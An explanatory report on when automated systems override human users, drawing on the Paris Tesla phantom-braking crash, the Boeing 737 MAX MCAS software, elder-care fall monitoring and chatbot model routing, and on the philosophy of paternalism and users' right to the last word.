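# When automated systems override human judgment: user participation and the design of overrides

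## What does it mean for a system to override a person?

A technical system overrides a person when it acts against, or in place of, what that person is doing or has chosen. A car brakes while its driver is pressing the accelerator. An insulin pump suspends delivery when the wearer's blood sugar falls too low. The builders of such systems usually give safety as the reason, and often the danger is real. But an override also carries out someone else's decision about the user, mostly made long beforehand and without asking them. Philosophers, engineers and regulators disagree about when that is acceptable and how much say the user should keep.

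*Rapport d’enquête technique sur l’accident d’un véhicule électrique* (2024), by BEA-TT, the French bureau that investigates land transport accidents, gives an unusually full account of an override in Paris on 11 December 2021. An off-duty taxi driver was taking his family to dinner in a Tesla Model 3. He was driving manually at about 20 km/h, with the Autopilot functions off. He slowed for two pedestrians beside some parked cars, then pressed the accelerator gently, to 28% of its travel, to pass them. Instead of speeding up, the car slowed from 18 to 8 km/h because its automatic emergency braking (AEB) had come on. AEB brakes the car when it detects an imminent collision and the driver has not braked enough. From the camera footage and the low speed, the investigators concluded that there was probably no real danger. An intervention made when the danger it responds to is not there is a false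 activation. Drivers and newspapers call it phantom braking.

The driver did not notice that the car had begun emergency braking. Only his stepdaughter, in the back seat, heard the warning chime, which she compared to a phone's message alert. He probably mistook the slowing for regenerative braking, which slows an electric car when the driver eases off the accelerator, and he pressed the accelerator to about 95%. On this model, pressing it beyond 90% cancels emergency braking, so the braking and the warning both stopped. He kept his foot on the accelerator, and the car sped up for about twenty seconds. It killed a cyclist at 118 km/h, hit street furniture at about 140 km/h and stopped only when it struck a van. About twenty people were hurt. BEA-TT concluded that the main cause was the driver's failure to understand that he was pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. It also listed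 as contributing factors that pressing the accelerator could cancel the braking and that the driver knew too little about how the car worked.

The braking was a system override. The driver's push on the accelerator was a user override (in a car, a driver override), in which a user cancels or overrules a system's action while it is happening. But this driver did not know there was anything to cancel. The software treated his hard press on the pedal as a decision to take back control, which he had not made. The existence of an override is therefore weak evidence that the user is in charge.

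Deactivation means switching a function off in advance, so that it does not act until someone switches it on again. Topalidou (2026), in *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’*, reports on eleven drivers who have filed a legal complaint, one of whom says she has to disable emergency braking every time she uses her car. People also say "deactivate" when they mean a user override, as BEA-TT does when it writes that the Paris driver "deactivated" the braking. A driver who overrides the braking rejects one intervention and keeps the protection for the next occasion, whereas deactivating it rejects every future intervention in advance, including the justified ones.

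### From informing to locking out

Systems can press on a person's conduct with very different force. The table runs from the weakest kind of intervention to the strongest.

| Intervention | What the system does | What the user can still do | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Presents a fact | Anything | The display shows the speed limit |
| Warn | Signals a danger and calls for a response | Anything, with the alarm sounding | A chime announces a likely collision |
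| Resist | Makes an action harder | The same action, with more force or a deliberate step | The accelerator pushes back at the speed limit |
| Intervene | Acts on the controls itself | Cancel, if the design allows it and there is time | The car brakes before a collision |
| Lock out | Refuses to let the user act | Nothing, until the condition lifts | The car will not start after a failed breath test |

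Informing and warning are not overrides, since the user still does everything. Resistance is a borderline case. Many systems on the road belong at the mild end. A French expert committee that BEA-TT cites counted about sixty kinds of driver aid in 2023, from those that only inform to those that carry out driving tasks in the driver's place.

Not every system action on the controls is an override that anyone would object to. Anti-lock brakes ease the pressure on a wheel that is about to lock, even though the driver is pressing for more. Electronic stability control compares the course the driver is steering with the course the car is taking, 25 times a second on the Paris car, and brakes to correct the difference. Both change how the car responds to the driver's inputs, but they help the driver do what he or she is trying to do. The interesting disputes begin with cases such as emergency braking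 that stops the car when the driver means to go on, because the system's action then replaces the user's aim.

Protection in any of the table's categories can be hard or soft. It is hard if the user cannot override it, and soft if it resists the user but yields to enough force or to a deliberate action. The Paris car had soft protection, which the driver could override by pressing hard on the accelerator or turning the wheel sharply. After the accident, BEA-TT asked Tesla to make the protection harder by stopping the accelerator from cancelling emergency braking. It also asked the French government to seek a change in the international rules so that drivers could no longer interrupt such braking at all. The investigators reasoned that the car would have stopped if the driver had been unable to interrupt the braking.

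That is surely right for a car doing 18 km/h in a city street, but it is harder to accept on a motorway. *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’*, in The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reports that Joanna Peyrache's Peugeot 208 slowed from 120 km/h to a standstill on the A40 near Lyon. By her account, the day was clear and the road ahead was empty. The car behind ran into hers and several people were injured. No expert examined the Peugeot, so her account is the only evidence of what set off the brakes, but if she is right, a driver in her position would want every possible means of cancelling them. Whether protection should be hard depends a good deal on how often the system is wrong and how much harm a wrong intervention does at that speed.

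### The parts of a decision

Engineers divide an override into several parts rather than treating it as a single decision by either the human or the machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate four kinds of function, each to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Their list begins when the system is already running. But somebody sets the rule beforehand, and somebody may review the result afterwards, so an account of who has a say must include both. If acquiring and analysing information are combined as detecting the situation, an override has five parts: setting the rule, detecting the situation, choosing the action, carrying it out and reviewing the result.

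In this report, participation means a user's share in a decision, whether in making the rule, choosing the settings, acting in the moment or contesting the result. A system can exclude its user from any of these.

Engineers and regulators decide how close an obstacle must be, and how certain the detection, before emergency braking starts. The Paris driver had no part in that decision and could hardly have found out what the rule was. His car's 307-page manual gives the range of speeds at which the braking works and warns in general terms of bends, fog and dirty sensors. But BEA-TT found no precise limits for the distance or reliability of detection, and concluded that a driver cannot know how well the system performs.

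The system then detects, chooses and acts too quickly for anyone to take part. A driver needs about a second, sometimes slightly more, to detect a hazard, identify it, decide and act. Emergency braking is designed to save that second, so it deliberately leaves the driver out of these steps. The problem in Paris was that the driver also did not know what the system was doing once it had begun to act. BEA-TT describes him with a term from human-factors research, "out of the loop", meaning that he was no longer aware of the state of a car he would soon have to control again.

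The Paris case was reviewed thoroughly afterwards because a man had died. Less serious accidents get much less scrutiny. The police asked for a technical appraisal of Peyrache's car, but the prosecutor's office declined. In a question to the government at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, a deputy complained that manufacturers mostly answer reports of phantom braking with "normal operation" or call them isolated cases. The car's data could settle the matter, but owners, independent garages and insurers can't read it directly, and in practice it is released only when a court orders an expert examination. The French state has since added a form to its online service Démarche numérique for drivers to report incidents. Drivers give the place, the type of road and which assistance systems were on, and say whether the manufacturer may contact them.

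Splitting the decision up like this changes what say people can reasonably ask for. A driver may not want a say in the half-second before a collision, but may still want one in how the system is set, or in the inquiry after the car brakes for no reason.

### Whose good is it for?

Designers override users for three kinds of reason, and the case for an override depends heavily on which of them applies.

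One reason to override a person is the user's own wellbeing, meaning how well the person's life goes for that person. This includes more than safety and health. A driver who gets home unhurt but shaken, and who no longer trusts the car, is worse off even though no injury is recorded. Overriding people for their own good is the classic case of paternalism, and Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas call it technology paternalism when a machine does this autonomously. Another reason is the safety of others. A breath-test device that keeps a drunk driver's car from starting protects the driver too, but few people would justify it mainly on that ground. The third reason is the interest of the operator, meaning whoever builds, runs or controls the system. Some American car lenders fit devices that stop a car from starting when the borrower falls behind on payments. These devices are technically similar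 to the breath-test device, but hardly anyone would defend both with the same argument.

In practice, a system can override a person for several reasons at once. Emergency braking protects both the people in the car and pedestrians in front of it, and it also helps sell the car. Euro NCAP, an independent body that tests new cars in Europe, awards up to five stars based on four scores: protection of occupants, protection of child passengers, protection of vulnerable road users such as cyclists, and driver assistance and crash avoidance. Buyers use the stars to compare models, so a manufacturer that tunes its brakes for the test serves occupants, pedestrians and its own sales.

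BEA-TT points out that Euro NCAP tests whether a car detects a target and reacts to it, but not whether the car brakes when nothing is there. A manufacturer therefore earns stars for braking and loses none for braking needlessly. Manufacturers have other reasons to avoid false activations, including a regulatory test and angry customers, so this does not show that commercial interest caused any particular one. But describing a system as "for your safety" may be accurate and still leave out the manufacturer's commercial interest.

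### Driver assistance and automated driving

All the functions described so far are driver-assistance systems, which warn, support or briefly overrule a driver who remains responsible for driving. European Union law, as BEA-TT summarises it, defines an automated vehicle as one that can move autonomously for certain periods without continuous supervision, although it may still require the driver to step in, and a fully automated vehicle as one that needs no supervision at all. The Paris Tesla could steer itself within a lane and keep its distance from the car in front, but its European certificate lists it as "non-automated" because the driver must constantly monitor both the road and the systems. The distinction matters because a system can override a driver only when someone is driving. Where no one is, a passenger may object to the route or ask to stop, but is not operating the pedals,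 so the system has no braking or acceleration to overrule. With driver assistance, the person and the system share the controls, and the person is responsible for the outcome. The Dutch Safety Board, which BEA-TT cites, found it paradoxical that the automation takes over the simple tasks and leaves the hard ones to a driver who must stay constantly alert in case it errs.

### Why cars are the case to measure

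Machines overrule people in many places, but these events are seldom recorded. A modern car records both the driver's actions and its own. The Paris driver testified that he had stamped on the brake with both feet and that the pedal would not move. The car's log showed no press on the brake pedal during the acceleration, and a police camera filmed the brake lights going out after the automatic braking and staying dark for the next four seconds. The records were incomplete. The regulation crash recorder keeps only the last five seconds before an impact, and the sequence lasted about twenty. Tesla's own log covered the rest but was missing some accelerator readings. Although BEA-TT never learned why the brakes came on, it could establish what the driver and the car each did, and in what order.

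Cars are also subject to written rules that take effect on set dates, so researchers can compare vehicles and countries with and without a function. New cars in the EU have had to carry emergency braking since July 2024, according to The Connexion. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the American regulator has just proposed moving its own deadline from September 2029 to September 2031.

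The results can be counted, including the failures. Peyrache's appeal for testimony drew more than 600 replies, which shows that many drivers are worried but gives little indication of how often the brakes misfire. Regulators can collect better evidence. A 2026 report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes federal requirements to report crashes that involve partial driving automation. The road-safety regulator NHTSA gathered reports of 347 incidents, 24 of them involving a crash or fire, in its inquiry into false emergency braking by Daimler trucks, and upgraded the inquiry to a full engineering analysis. But in July 2026 it closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

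## How do automated systems leave users out of decisions about them?

People can be left out of a decision because they do not know about it, or because they know about it but have no say. Both were true of the Paris driver, who did not notice that his car was braking and had no part in the rule that made it brake. The two problems need different remedies, and a company can solve one without solving the other.

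### What users do not know

Sometimes nobody tells the user that a system exists. Boeing left a piece of flight-control software out of its manuals for the 737 MAX, and in 2018 the pilots of a Lion Air flight had to counteract that software.

More often people know about the system but cannot tell when it has acted, as happened in Paris.

A user may also see what a system does but be unable to learn the rule it followed. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* is a study by researchers in Oxford and Bristol of automated decisions in care, aviation and driver monitoring. It describes a computer model that helps an English council choose which older people to phone about their risk of falling. Part of the method is the supplier's intellectual property, and only the supplier can see how that part works, so neither the older people nor the council can learn the rule.

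Users are least likely to notice that they have been left out when a system withholds options from them. If a shopping app hides the more expensive T-shirts, or the council's model scores someone too low for a telephone call, that person doesn't see that anything is missing. They therefore have no reason to ask about it, unlike someone who knows a rule exists but cannot find out what it is.

### Where users lose a say

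Users seldom help write the rules an automated system follows, and those rules limit every later choice. Settings give users another chance to have a say, but the person a setting affects does not always choose it. In a care home, for example, staff may decide whether a fall sensor raises the alarm when a resident sits up in bed or only when the resident gets out.

Users have no say in a decision as it happens if the system acts too fast for them to respond or gives them no way to cancel. A cancel option they don't know about is little better. Whether they have a say afterwards depends on whether somebody is willing to review the decision and whether they have evidence. Joanna Peyrache, whose Peugeot stopped on the motorway, had only her own account.

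A driver whose car has a breath-test device knows from the result why the engine will not start, but can do nothing until the device allows another try. A patient with an implanted defibrillator may likewise understand the device well and still be unable to refuse a shock. Better explanations would not give either of them more say in what the device does.

Users can also have a say over a setting but only a rough idea of what they are choosing. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) describes Tesla drivers who can choose among driving styles with names such as "Chill" and "Mad Max" but have to find out on the road what each one changes.

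### The flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing built the 737 MAX by fitting an existing aircraft with larger engines, which sat higher and further forward on the wing. At a steep angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), their thrust pushed the nose up further and created a risk of stalling. In one test manoeuvre, the pilot's control column also lost resistance in a way certification rules do not allow. Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated a steep angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. It worked automatically, and only while a pilot was flying by hand.

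On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 reported a falsely steep angle. MCAS activated more than twenty times in about six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019 false sensor readings set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people on board.

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of what pilots knew. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which harshly criticizes both Boeing and the regulator but relies largely on Boeing's own emails and test records. In 2013 Boeing set out to keep MCAS from being classified as a new function, because a new function would have meant higher costs, closer scrutiny during certification and more pilot training. Boeing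 described MCAS to Southwest Airlines in 2014, on two slides of a 75-page presentation, but the information did not reach the airline's pilots.

On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and gave it more power over the aircraft. A few hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to let the company delete MCAS from the flight crew manual. Forkner wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated far outside normal flying. "Transparent" here meant that pilots would not notice the software, nearly the opposite of what it means to people who want automated decisions to be open to scrutiny. The FAA agreed to the request. The committee's staff could not establish whether anyone had told Forkner about the redesign. The final report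 by Indonesia's accident investigators found that neither the flight manual nor crew training included information about MCAS, according to The Phnom Penh Post.

Boeing also considered a cockpit warning light for MCAS but dropped the idea. The light would have come on when MCAS failed to activate, so it would not have signaled the activations that brought down the two aircraft. Pilots would at least have learned from it that the system existed. Another alert, meant to show when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, did not work on more than 80% of the fleet because of a software fault. Boeing had known this since August 2017 but did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

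Pilots could override MCAS, but doing so depended on recognising what was happening. The electric trim switches halted and reversed the stabiliser's movement, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. To stop it for good, the crew had to use both stabiliser cut-out switches. Pulling back on the control column would have been a quicker override, but, as *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* points out, it did not disable MCAS.

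Boeing assumed that pilots would deal with an unwanted activation of MCAS within four seconds, because it would look like a "runaway stabiliser", a fault that every pilot trains for. In a simulator in 2012, one test pilot reacted in about four seconds with a colleague's help, but another took more than ten and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the danger of a slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House committee found no sign that it had told the FAA. Even Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved MCAS, did not know about that simulator test, or that the software relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly.

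The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which the House committee quotes at length, compares the four-second assumption with what happened on three flights, the two that crashed and an earlier Lion Air flight that landed safely. The pilots responded differently on each flight, and never in the way Boeing had assumed. A failed sensor triggers MCAS and also sets off several alarms, some of which contradict one another. Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with the combination.

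It is hard to say how much a page in the manual would have helped. Eight days after the first crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that described the nose-down movement and the switches that stop it, without naming MCAS. The Ethiopian flight still crashed four months later. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, recreated the emergency in a simulator. Even knowing what was coming, he concluded that crews could have run out of time and height before solving the problem. The writer William Langewiesche puts more weight on the crews' performance. On either view, the pilots needed more than information. Boeing's later redesign gave pilots control that a bulletin could not, by making MCAS compare both sensors, activate only once and never overpower a pilot who pulls on the control column.

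### Monitoring in the care of older people

Unlike pilots, who are trained and have switches within reach, older people in care often have neither training in the systems around them nor any controls. *Social and societal issues in AAL*, by Lutz, Miguel and colleagues, reviews the research on "active assisted living", sensors and software that monitor older or frail people at home or in care. These systems can help people live independently for longer. The review also discusses how they make surveillance seem normal and change the relationship between carers and the people they look after.

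A common example is the fall sensor, a device on the wall of a resident's room. Its software uses depth measurements to identify the person and the furniture, and calls staff when it detects a fall. Some models also call staff when a resident sits up or leaves the bed, so that someone can arrive before a fall. The resident may have no button to press or setting to change. False alarms bring staff to people who are quietly watching television, and a carer who kneels by the bed to talk can also set one off.

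Karl Landsteiner University's *Combining artificial intelligence and care* (2026) summarises interviews with residents, carers and developers in Austria about three technologies: a fall sensor, the social robot Pepper and the robotic seal Paro. The researchers found that some residents change their daily routines because of the fall sensor, and some deliberately engage with it to understand it better. Developers and care staff often overlook this.

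The finding undermines a common excuse for leaving residents out, that they are too frail or uninterested to take part. The changed routines are harder to interpret. Some residents may have been experimenting with the sensor to learn about it, while others may have given something up by getting up less often or moving differently to avoid setting off an alarm. The university's summary does not distinguish between the two, and neither amounts to agreeing to the sensor. Explanations seem to help with the other technologies, since Paro worked well when someone explained to residents how it worked. Pepper, which the researchers thought was based on assumptions about what older people like, entertained some residents but saved the staff no work.

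The English system for predicting falls leaves people out earlier, before any carer has met them. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* draws on five months that one of its researchers spent working among the people installing the system. Language software searches the notes that social care staff write about each person and lists the risks it finds. A second program then estimates how likely a risk of falling is to appear in that person's notes within the next nine months. Call-centre staff telephone everyone above a set score, ask a fixed series of questions and may offer an exercise class or a safety check of the home.

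The software chose who would get a telephone call, and a person on that call decided what care they received. The project team often reminded one another that the software did not decide anyone's care, but who seems to be in charge depends on which step counts as "the decision". The team also planned for people to check the results, but only to find those who should not be on the list, such as people who had died or already lived in a care home. No one was going to search the thousands of people scored as low-risk for those the model had missed. The model predicts what staff will write rather than falls themselves, so a person with rare visits or thin notes could score low for reasons unrelated to falling.

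This model decides something about people who do not know it exists, and the people harmed by a mistake are the least likely to discover it. It does not strictly override anyone, because the older person has not yet made a choice.

### Chatbots that judge their users

Companies that run chatbots also draw conclusions about their users and change the service accordingly. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would pass some conversations showing signs of acute distress to a slower "reasoning" model, overriding the user's choice of model. The company's reason was the user's wellbeing, and a person in crisis may well be better off with the more careful answer. But the user never sees the reply that the chosen model would have given, and so cannot judge whether the switch helped.

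OpenAI has also begun to estimate users' ages. In January 2026 it described software that estimates whether someone is under 18 from signs such as the age of the account and the hours when the person is active. Users it classifies as minors get a more restricted service. Adults who are misclassified can lift the restrictions by proving their age, for instance with a selfie.

Users know more and have more say here than they do with the distress detection. They can learn in general terms what the software looks at, and they can get a wrong result reversed. But they cannot tell which of their habits made them look like a teenager, and they have to hand over more personal information to correct the mistake. Being able to reverse a wrong result also does not help a sixteen-year-old whom the software has judged correctly.

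### The explanations that drivers construct

When people cannot learn a system's rule, they form what researchers call a folk theory, an informal explanation based on experience. Perry and Ammari interviewed 16 American drivers for 45 to 90 minutes each about cars that can steer and control their own speed under the driver's supervision. All had owned and driven their cars for at least six months.

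Most of the drivers' theories concerned what the car could "see". One woman, whose car braked suddenly at 75 miles an hour with traffic behind it, suspected that the shadows of overpasses were the cause. A man whose car tried to stop at the crest of a hill thought it could not see the road on the other side. Another had noticed his system disengaging on empty roads in Montana and North Dakota, and concluded that it needed other traffic to keep working. Several drivers could not explain phantom braking. One wondered whether the front camera was affected by an "optical illusion" but admitted that he had not worked it out.

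Drivers use these guesses to decide when to trust the car. One man switched the system off near crowded boardwalks because he thought it would not cope. That was probably wise, but a driver who guessed wrong could trust the system just as confidently where it cannot cope.

The interviews also show how little say drivers have after something goes wrong. Only one of the sixteen had used the button that sends a recording to the manufacturer's engineers. He pressed it repeatedly on the gravel road to his home, where the car kept jerking, and eventually an update reduced the problem. He never learned whether his reports contributed to it. Only one Tesla driver could give the researchers her car's data logs, and she could because California law entitles residents to their data. None of the drivers knew whether others had met the same faults in the same places, though a manufacturer with data from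 its whole fleet could presumably find out.

Perry and Ammari's study shows that experienced and interested owners can use a system for months and still be guessing at why it brakes. Its evidence is too limited to support their broader conclusion that current designs "systematically exclude" drivers from any real part in governing the software. They found their drivers through social media, a research-volunteer website and flyers at charging stations. Thirteen were men and twelve drove Teslas, so the group cannot represent drivers in general. The drivers described events from memory, and the study did not check their theories against what the cars had detected. Most had never tried to send structured feedback, so they may have overlooked some existing channels. American drivers can, for instance, complain to the road-safety regulator NHTSA.

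### Restrictions that nobody resists

Those drivers at least knew that something had happened. People tend to push back when they feel that someone is limiting their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. It can be unhelpful, as when someone rejects good dietary advice because it sounds like an order, but it also protects people by prompting them to object, look for a way round or go elsewhere. People presumably won't respond this way to a restriction they don't notice.

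The 2025 preprint *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* tested this idea online with 137 people, who had to buy a T-shirt from a web shop while a budgeting app influenced the purchase to varying degrees. In the control condition, the app did nothing. In the others, it nudged the shopper, imposed a reversible restriction, imposed an irreversible one, or restricted the choice covertly. Participants gave their reactions right after shopping and again after reading about how artificial intelligence can support decisions and become paternalistic. The authors conclude that people have difficulty mounting their normal defences against highly paternalistic systems, and call this a "reactance deficit".

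The second round of questions is useful because it lets the researchers compare people's reactions before and after they understand what such an app can do. It also weakens the test, since reading about the dangers of paternalistic software may itself prompt people to report more annoyance. With five conditions, each group had only about 27 members if the researchers divided them evenly. The purchase was also imaginary and involved only a T-shirt, so the result may not carry over to a car that brakes by itself or a sensor in a bedroom.

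The argument does not depend on the experiment, however. A company that hears no complaints about a hidden restriction has learned very little, because the people affected would be silent whether or not they approved. The older people the English council never telephoned did not complain either. Silence is better evidence of approval when people know about the restriction and can easily object.

### When hiding or simplifying helps

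Designers have good reasons for not telling users everything. An emergency brake has to act before there is time for an explanation. Too many messages can be as harmful as too few, and the 737 MAX pilots had too many alarms to deal with as well as too little information. Detailed explanations can also make people feel more steered. The reasonable form of Forkner's argument was that an airliner has many systems and pilots have limited attention, so a manual should concentrate on what they will use.

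Secrecy can also stop people from cheating. Cars that share the driving need to check that the driver is paying attention. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* notes that drivers have a strong incentive to fool this check, since they bought the system to make driving easier. A driver who knows that the car checks only for movement of the steering wheel can easily deceive it. On this argument, a designer should disclose as little as possible.

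Most of these reasons justify leaving out detail or explaining at another time, but not hiding that a system exists. A car can display an explanation after it has braked, and an airline can teach pilots about MCAS in a classroom. Forkner's argument works for software that quietly helps pilots do what they are trying to do, but MCAS could push the nose down while the pilot was pulling it up. People need to know about a system that can act against them, even if it will rarely do so. To prevent cheating, the study suggests checks that are harder to fool, such as cameras that follow the driver's gaze, which require drivers to watch the road even if they know how the cameras work.

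Reactance gives designers a less respectable reason for concealment. If people resist advice and restrictions that would do them good, a designer may be tempted to hide a restriction so that nobody objects. This might well work, and it might make some users safer. But it prevents complaints from people with good grounds for objecting as well as from people who are merely irritated, and the designer can't tell how many of each there are.

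## When is it right to overrule people for their own good?

A designer who hides a restriction to avoid complaints may sincerely believe that users are better off with it. Philosophers call it paternalism when someone interferes with people for their own good. The case for it, as Arneson (1998) puts it in *Paternalism*, is that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, we have no reason not to. Some opponents answer that allowing paternalism does more harm than good in the long run. Others believe that people have a right to run their own lives, which paternalism violates even when it turns out well.

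### What counts as paternalism

*Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a widely used definition of the term. Someone acts paternalistically when they interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because the interference will promote that person's good. Autonomy here means running one's own life. Acting without consent is broader than acting against someone's will, because people may not know what is happening to them. The Paris driver did not notice his car's emergency braking, so he neither agreed nor objected to it.

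A seat-belt alarm fits the definition, though it is a mild case. The driver can still drive without the belt but has to put up with the noise. *Internal and External Paternalism* counts interference with a person's decision-making as well as their actions, so a noise that wears down a driver's resolve surely qualifies. Few drivers asked for the alarm. It mainly protects the person whose choice it interferes with, although an unbelted passenger can also injure others in the car.

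Whether a speed limiter is paternalistic depends largely on who switches it on. A driver who sets one to 110 km/h before a long trip has consented to it, so it isn't paternalistic even if it holds the car back an hour later. A limiter that an employer or the state imposes interferes without the driver's consent, but largely to protect other road users. Defending it only as a way to keep the driver safe would be paternalistic, and there are better arguments for it.

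Emergency braking is the least clear of the three. If a driver hasn't seen the lorry ahead, the braking does what he would want, and it is odd to say that it interferes with his autonomy. It clearly does interfere if he means to go on, as the Paris driver did. But the engineers also designed the braking to protect pedestrians, so the word "only" in the definition would mean that it isn't paternalism. Dworkin wonders whether that condition is too strong. A workable test is whether the override would still be justified if we ignored the driver's own good. Braking for a pedestrian easily passes this test, but braking to save the driver from denting his bumper on a bollard fails it, and the objections to paternalism then apply in full.

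### Informed and uninformed choices

Soft paternalists would interfere with a person's choice only if it is uninformed or involuntary. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If we cannot warn him because he speaks only Japanese, a soft paternalist would stop him by force to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist would let him go, but a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him.

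These labels describe reasons for interfering, whereas hard and soft protection describe whether the user can override a device. A breath-test device is hard protection, yet a soft paternalist could defend it because a drunk person has hardly thought through the decision to drive.

Soft paternalism covers much of what emergency braking does, because a driver about to hit something he has not seen is like the man at the bridge. An accelerator that pushes back at the speed limit also follows Mill's procedure. The resistance alerts the driver to the limit, and a driver who presses through it seems to know about it and want to go faster. But the software has to infer his state of mind from the position of a pedal, and in Paris it inferred wrongly. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, sees the same problem with apps that give health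 advice, and finds it hard to imagine how an app could check whether its user is deciding autonomously.

The line between soft and hard paternalism also tends to move, because a risky choice easily looks uninformed to someone who would not make it. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope accuses Joel Feinberg, the leading writer on the subject, of stretching the definition of soft paternalism to justify restrictions that are really hard paternalism.

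Another distinction is between mistakes about means and mistakes about ends. A weak paternalist, in Dworkin's terms, would make a driver wear a seat belt if he cares more about safety than convenience, because going without it defeats his own aim. Only a strong paternalist would force a helmet on a motorcyclist who really does prefer the wind in her hair to being safer. A seat-belt alarm cannot distinguish a driver who forgot the belt from one who thought about it and decided against it, so it sounds for both.

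### Technology paternalism and the last word

In *Technology paternalism*, Spiekermann and Pallas (2006) wrote about ubiquitous computing, the idea of building computers into everyday objects so seamlessly that people stop noticing them. They feared that such objects would start to control their owners, and called this technology paternalism. Their definition, quoted by Kinder, Ball and Busby (2007) in *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*, covers machines that act autonomously and without control, and that their owners cannot overrule.

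According to *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions* (Nova, 2008), technology paternalism differs from ordinary paternalism because machines act autonomously and the rules in their code can make them "absolute" forces that nobody can overrule. A driver can't argue with a seat-belt alarm, one of Spiekermann and Pallas's examples, the way a patient can argue with a paternalistic doctor.

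The definition works better as an addition to the ordinary notion than as a replacement. It does not mention the owner's good, so on its own it would include a device that stops a borrower's car after a missed payment. It also covers only owners, and systems often overrule people who do not own them, such as care-home residents monitored by fall sensors.

Kinder and colleagues, who studied road building and maintenance in Britain, suggest that the problem may not be new. Strict safety rules already governed the work, and a device introduced into such a workplace may simply enforce the paternalism that was there before. They also found that both managers and workers invoked health and safety to further their own aims. Managers might present a satellite-tracking system in a van as a safety measure, while the drivers might see it as a means of control, a toy or a status symbol. These findings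 are a good reason not to take "for your own good" at face value. But Kinder and colleagues underrate the difference that automatic enforcement makes. A foreman can overlook a breach of the rules when there is a good reason for it, whereas a device can do so only if its designer foresaw the reason. Nova imagines a fridge that calls the emergency services because a grandmother hasn't opened it for two weeks, when she has gone to visit her grandson.

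Spiekermann and Pallas propose a general "right for the last word" as a remedy. People should normally be able to overrule a machine's decisions, and designers and regulators should think very carefully before making exceptions.

The right to the last word is hard to grant in several situations. People cannot use it if they don't notice that a machine has acted. Spiekermann and Pallas recognised that technology meant to go unnoticed conflicts with control that requires attention, and they doubted that anyone could fully resolve this conflict. Emergency braking also leaves too little time, so drivers can have the last word only by cancelling the braking once it has begun or deactivating it beforehand.

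A person's impaired judgment can be a reason to deny them the final say. A breath-test device, for example, would be pointless if a drunk driver could overrule it. Danger to others can also be a reason, because the driver is then deciding for people who have no control over the car, such as a pedestrian in front of it. Overruling the driver to protect the pedestrian is easier to justify than overruling him for his own good, because it does not depend on anyone knowing better than he does what is good for him.

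### The defibrillator as a moral proxy

The philosopher Jason Millar reaches a similar conclusion from medical ethics. His paper *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015) tells the story of Jane, a fictional patient based on real patients' accounts. After a heart attack, Jane agrees to have an implantable defibrillator, which monitors her heartbeat and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. Three years later, in a meeting at work, she feels light-headed and then feels as if a horse has kicked her in the chest. The device delivers seven series of shocks, and her doctors tell her that it performed perfectly and saved her life. But it would also shock her at the end of her life, when she might no longer want to be resuscitated, and she cannot switch it off herself.

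Millar's argument has four premises:

1. Some devices settle moral questions as they operate. Whether to resuscitate Jane is a moral question, and her defibrillator settles it by shocking her or, once somebody has deactivated it, by doing nothing.
2. A device that settles such a question for its user plays the part of a moral proxy, the person who makes healthcare decisions for a patient who cannot.
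3. A human proxy should decide as the patient would. An ideal proxy makes no decisions at all and only passes on the patient's wishes.
4. When patients can decide for themselves, nobody should decide for them. Doctors once did so routinely, and medicine has since replaced that practice with informed consent.

The device should therefore act on its user's wishes, so designers should let users choose the morally important settings and should explain any default. Millar rejects the view that devices are morally neutral tools, but the argument does not require machines to have minds. Millar thinks it is enough for designers to treat a device as if it were a proxy.

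Medical opinion largely agrees about defibrillators. Resuscitation Council UK (2020) treats discussing whether to deactivate the shocks as part of good care for the dying. If a device combines a pacemaker and a defibrillator, clinicians can turn off the shocks without stopping the pacing. *Who Controls the Medical Technology Placed in Our Bodies?* (2025) describes a hospice patient who wanted his device deactivated so that it would not prolong his dying. The ethics consultants' analysis supported deactivation.

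A patient who controls the device might switch it off by accident or in a moment of despair. Millar accepts safeguards against accidents but thinks it paternalistic to put a gatekeeper between competent patients and their deliberate choice. This argument is persuasive for a dying patient who has thought the matter over, but less so for someone who decides during one bad night. A short delay with a chance to talk to a doctor would be closer to Mill's treatment of the man at the bridge than to hard paternalism.

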